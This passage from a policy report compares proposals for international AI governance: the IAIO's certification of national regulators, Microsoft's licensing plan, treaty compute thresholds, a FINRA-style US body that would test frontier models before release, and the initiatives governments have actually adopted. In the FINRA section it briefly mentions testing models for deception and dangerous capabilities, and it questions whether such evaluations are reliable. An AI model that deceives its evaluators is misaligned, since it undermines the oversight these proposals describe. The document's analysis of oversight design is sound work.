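Microsoft's editors concluded that working out which functions AI governance needs matters more than choosing the best single model. They list four functions: managing global risks, setting standards and getting countries to apply them consistently, building scientific agreement, and widening access to AI. They place the FATF under standards, with ICAO, the IAEA and the main banking bodies.

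This is sensible advice, but giving countries access to a technology can conflict with enforcing standards. An IAIO that withheld chips from countries awaiting assessment, for example, would restrict access to enforce its standards. The two functions support each other at the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear power in return for inspections.

Microsoft also put forward a plan of its own that borrows from ICAO and the FATF. AI safety institutes would write common standards, and each government would apply them to developers and computing companies on its territory. Suppose the developer in Kelland, the invented country from earlier examples, wants to train a very capable model on chips rented abroad. The process would run roughly as follows:

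1. The developer notifies Kelland's government before training and explains how it will assess and reduce the risks.
2. The cloud company asks for proof of that notification, and tells its own government that it is supplying a very large amount of compute.
3. The two governments compare the reports. A large training run without a matching notification would stand out.
4. Once the institutes have agreed on safety standards, Kelland's government or an accredited assessor approves the model, and the other countries can recognize that approval. Cloud companies need licences from their own governments.

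Microsoft's plan would create a licensing system much like the IAIO's, but without the IAIO itself. It has no procedure for reviewing Kelland's regulator and wouldn't ban trade with Kelland if the regulator did its job badly. If Kelland carelessly approved a dangerous model, its partners might accept the approval without knowing about the mistake. The FATF uses mutual evaluation to catch weak regulators, and Microsoft's plan would be stronger with something similar.

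### Certification in later research

Before the IAIO paper came out, Robert Trager discussed certification on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Researchers have often cited the paper for its details rather than its central idea.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 review of treaty proposals, presents the IAIO as a way for states to reach an agreement without a treaty. It also compares the IAIO's example threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP with other suggestions: 10²¹ from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the lowest of these in 29 days.

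The proposals differ even more in what they would allow above the threshold. Kelland's developer plans to train a model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its prospects would depend heavily on which proposal governments adopted.

| Proposal | Relevant threshold (FLOP) | What would happen to Kelland's model |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | 10²⁴ | The developer could build it with a national licence |
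| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ for the second of two thresholds | Only a multinational consortium could build it |
| Bilge | 10²³, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Only a joint international laboratory could build it |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | It would fall below the compute threshold, but other criteria might still cover it |

Miotti, Wasil and Bilge propose taking the most powerful models away from private developers. Anyone who accepts their reasoning will probably find the IAIO too weak, because it leaves the decision to a government that may want its own developer to win.

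The review itself recommends a treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine each developer's models, security and management, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give an international network power over individual projects, a power that Trager and colleagues wanted to leave to national regulators.

According to the review, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, doubt that governments can create any new institution soon. They point to rivalry between states, differences between US, Chinese and European policy, and the slow work of negotiating and ratifying agreements. They would instead strengthen the "regime complex", the loose collection of organizations, summits and standards bodies that already deal with AI. Different states could join different parts of it.

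This is a serious objection to the IAIO, even though it needs no treaty. The FATF is only a partial counterexample, because it began as a new body but then gained strength from other organizations. Morse notes that states wrote the FATF's recommendations on terrorist financing into UN Security Council resolutions, which gave them more legal weight. AI standards could take the same route, starting in a small group and moving to the UN once enough states accepted them. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, but its resolutions do not generally bind states.

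Other researchers have engaged with the IAIO more critically, among them Abungu and colleagues on the Global South and Belfield on non-proliferation.

Some of the researchers who proposed the IAIO have since worked on other designs. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad duties first and adds detailed protocols later. They keep market access as an incentive to join. Lennart Heim's later work on cloud computing suggests a body like the FATF to align national rules, but does not suggest certifying states. Harack, however, restated the case for certification in 2024. Villalobos and Heim may still support the IAIO, since researchers often explore several designs at once.

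Ansari's survey of hardware controls takes up Heim's version of the idea and does not discuss certifying states. Ansari expects governments to build up controls in stages, starting by harmonizing their domestic rules on the FATF's model. The tools for this stage, such as cloud billing records and customer checks, are mostly ready. Pairs of states would then make agreements backed by export controls and chip tracking. A treaty with inspections like the IAEA's would come last, because many of the tools for verifying it, such as meters built into chips, still need years of work.

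The timing is tight. Ansari cites estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would therefore be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for governments to require these features until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

On this view, FATF-style coordination is worth starting now, but it cannot replace a treaty. Most of the available tools help a government supervise companies on its own territory but give a suspicious foreign government little proof of compliance. The main exception is physical inspection of data centres, which Ansari rates as ready for use and well suited to a treaty. The IAIO's design mostly avoids such inspections.

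### A US body modelled on FINRA

In 2026 FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers, became a more prominent model for AI governance than the Financial Action Task Force. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI based on FINRA. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

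Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself.

| | Hassabis's standards body | IAIO |
|---|---|---|
| What it would judge | A model before release | A state's regulatory system |
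| Who would apply | The developer | The government |
| Cost of staying out | None at first; later, no release in the United States | Loss of AI trade with certified states |
| What it could miss | Models that a company uses only internally | Dangers in a model that a competent regulator overlooked |

Under the IAIO, Kelland's developer could lose its foreign customers because Kelland's government had passed a poor law. Under Hassabis's plan, the developer could presumably submit its model itself and sell it in the United States even if Kelland had no AI law. That would be fairer to a careful company in a badly regulated country. But it would give Kelland's government no reason to supervise its other developers, and a reckless developer could still sell elsewhere.

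A US body that tests models would also have fewer cases open at once than an IAIO that assesses states. Epoch AI's central projection implies about 170 new notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, or about 57 a year. If each review took 30 days, the US body would have about five in progress at any time. An IAIO that assessed 33 states a year and took 18 months on each would have about 50. This estimate somewhat understates the US body's caseload, because companies also release many updated versions of their models.

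Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no position. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the US standards agency, NIST. All three think the FINRA model could be reasonable, but that its success depends on choices nobody has settled yet.

One of those choices is who funds the body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry governors, but the public governors can acquire conflicts too.

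They would separate funding by task. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest organizations would run the evaluations, with a national-security research institute such as RAND working alongside a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers would promise funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

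A body that could examine every leading company's models before release would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The three authors suggest publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings only to the developer concerned, and classifying information about the most dangerous capabilities. The IAIO could use a similar system, with its assessors relying mainly on the public ratings, but they would then see less of the evidence, as they would under the proposal's "firewall".

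The tests may not be reliable enough for a pass-or-fail decision. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The review also cites Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests a randomized trial with non-experts as a more convincing test, but one would be hard to fit into 30 days.

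Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy therefore recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring them continuously, instead of certifying one model at one point in time. That would bring the US body closer to the FATF, whose assessors also check whether controls work in practice. The reviews would still cover companies rather than states.

They also expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Wider representation could also help American companies, because foreign customers would have more reason to trust the body's approval.

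Reserved seats would let allies help decide how the body tests models, but not review American regulation. China and most other countries could do neither. This would be closer to an international advisory board than to the FATF, whose members review one another.

Compulsory review before release could still help an IAIO later. It might count as a "close substitute" for the federal licence that the United States lacks, although it would not cover the data centres that train the models.

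### What governments have adopted

Microsoft's survey of official initiatives from roughly spring 2023 to spring 2024 covers the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the first AI Safety Summit. None of the initiatives it describes would certify states' regulation of AI or list the states that fall short. By May 2024, 49 countries had joined a group supporting the Hiroshima process, but the reporting it planned was for companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* covers developments up to early 2025 and notes a common complaint that many initiatives rely on voluntary promises or broad principles. It also describes a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

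In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to setting up an independent scientific panel on AI, a model closer to the IPCC than to the FATF. Morse recommends this model for governments that do not yet agree on the risks.

AI safety institutes have begun to evaluate models together, but not to review one another's governments. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

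The EU's AI Act goes further towards recognizing another country's system. It allows the EU to accept assessments by a foreign testing body if the body meets the Act's requirements and the EU has an agreement with its country. But the EU would be judging the testing body's competence, not how well the foreign government regulated its developers.

The rescinded US export framework sorted countries into tiers with trade consequences, but the US government drew up the list alone. A country could not move up by passing an international review of its AI laws.

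Norway and Finland's proposal of September 2026 would create an international institution, but the published account does not mention certificates for states.
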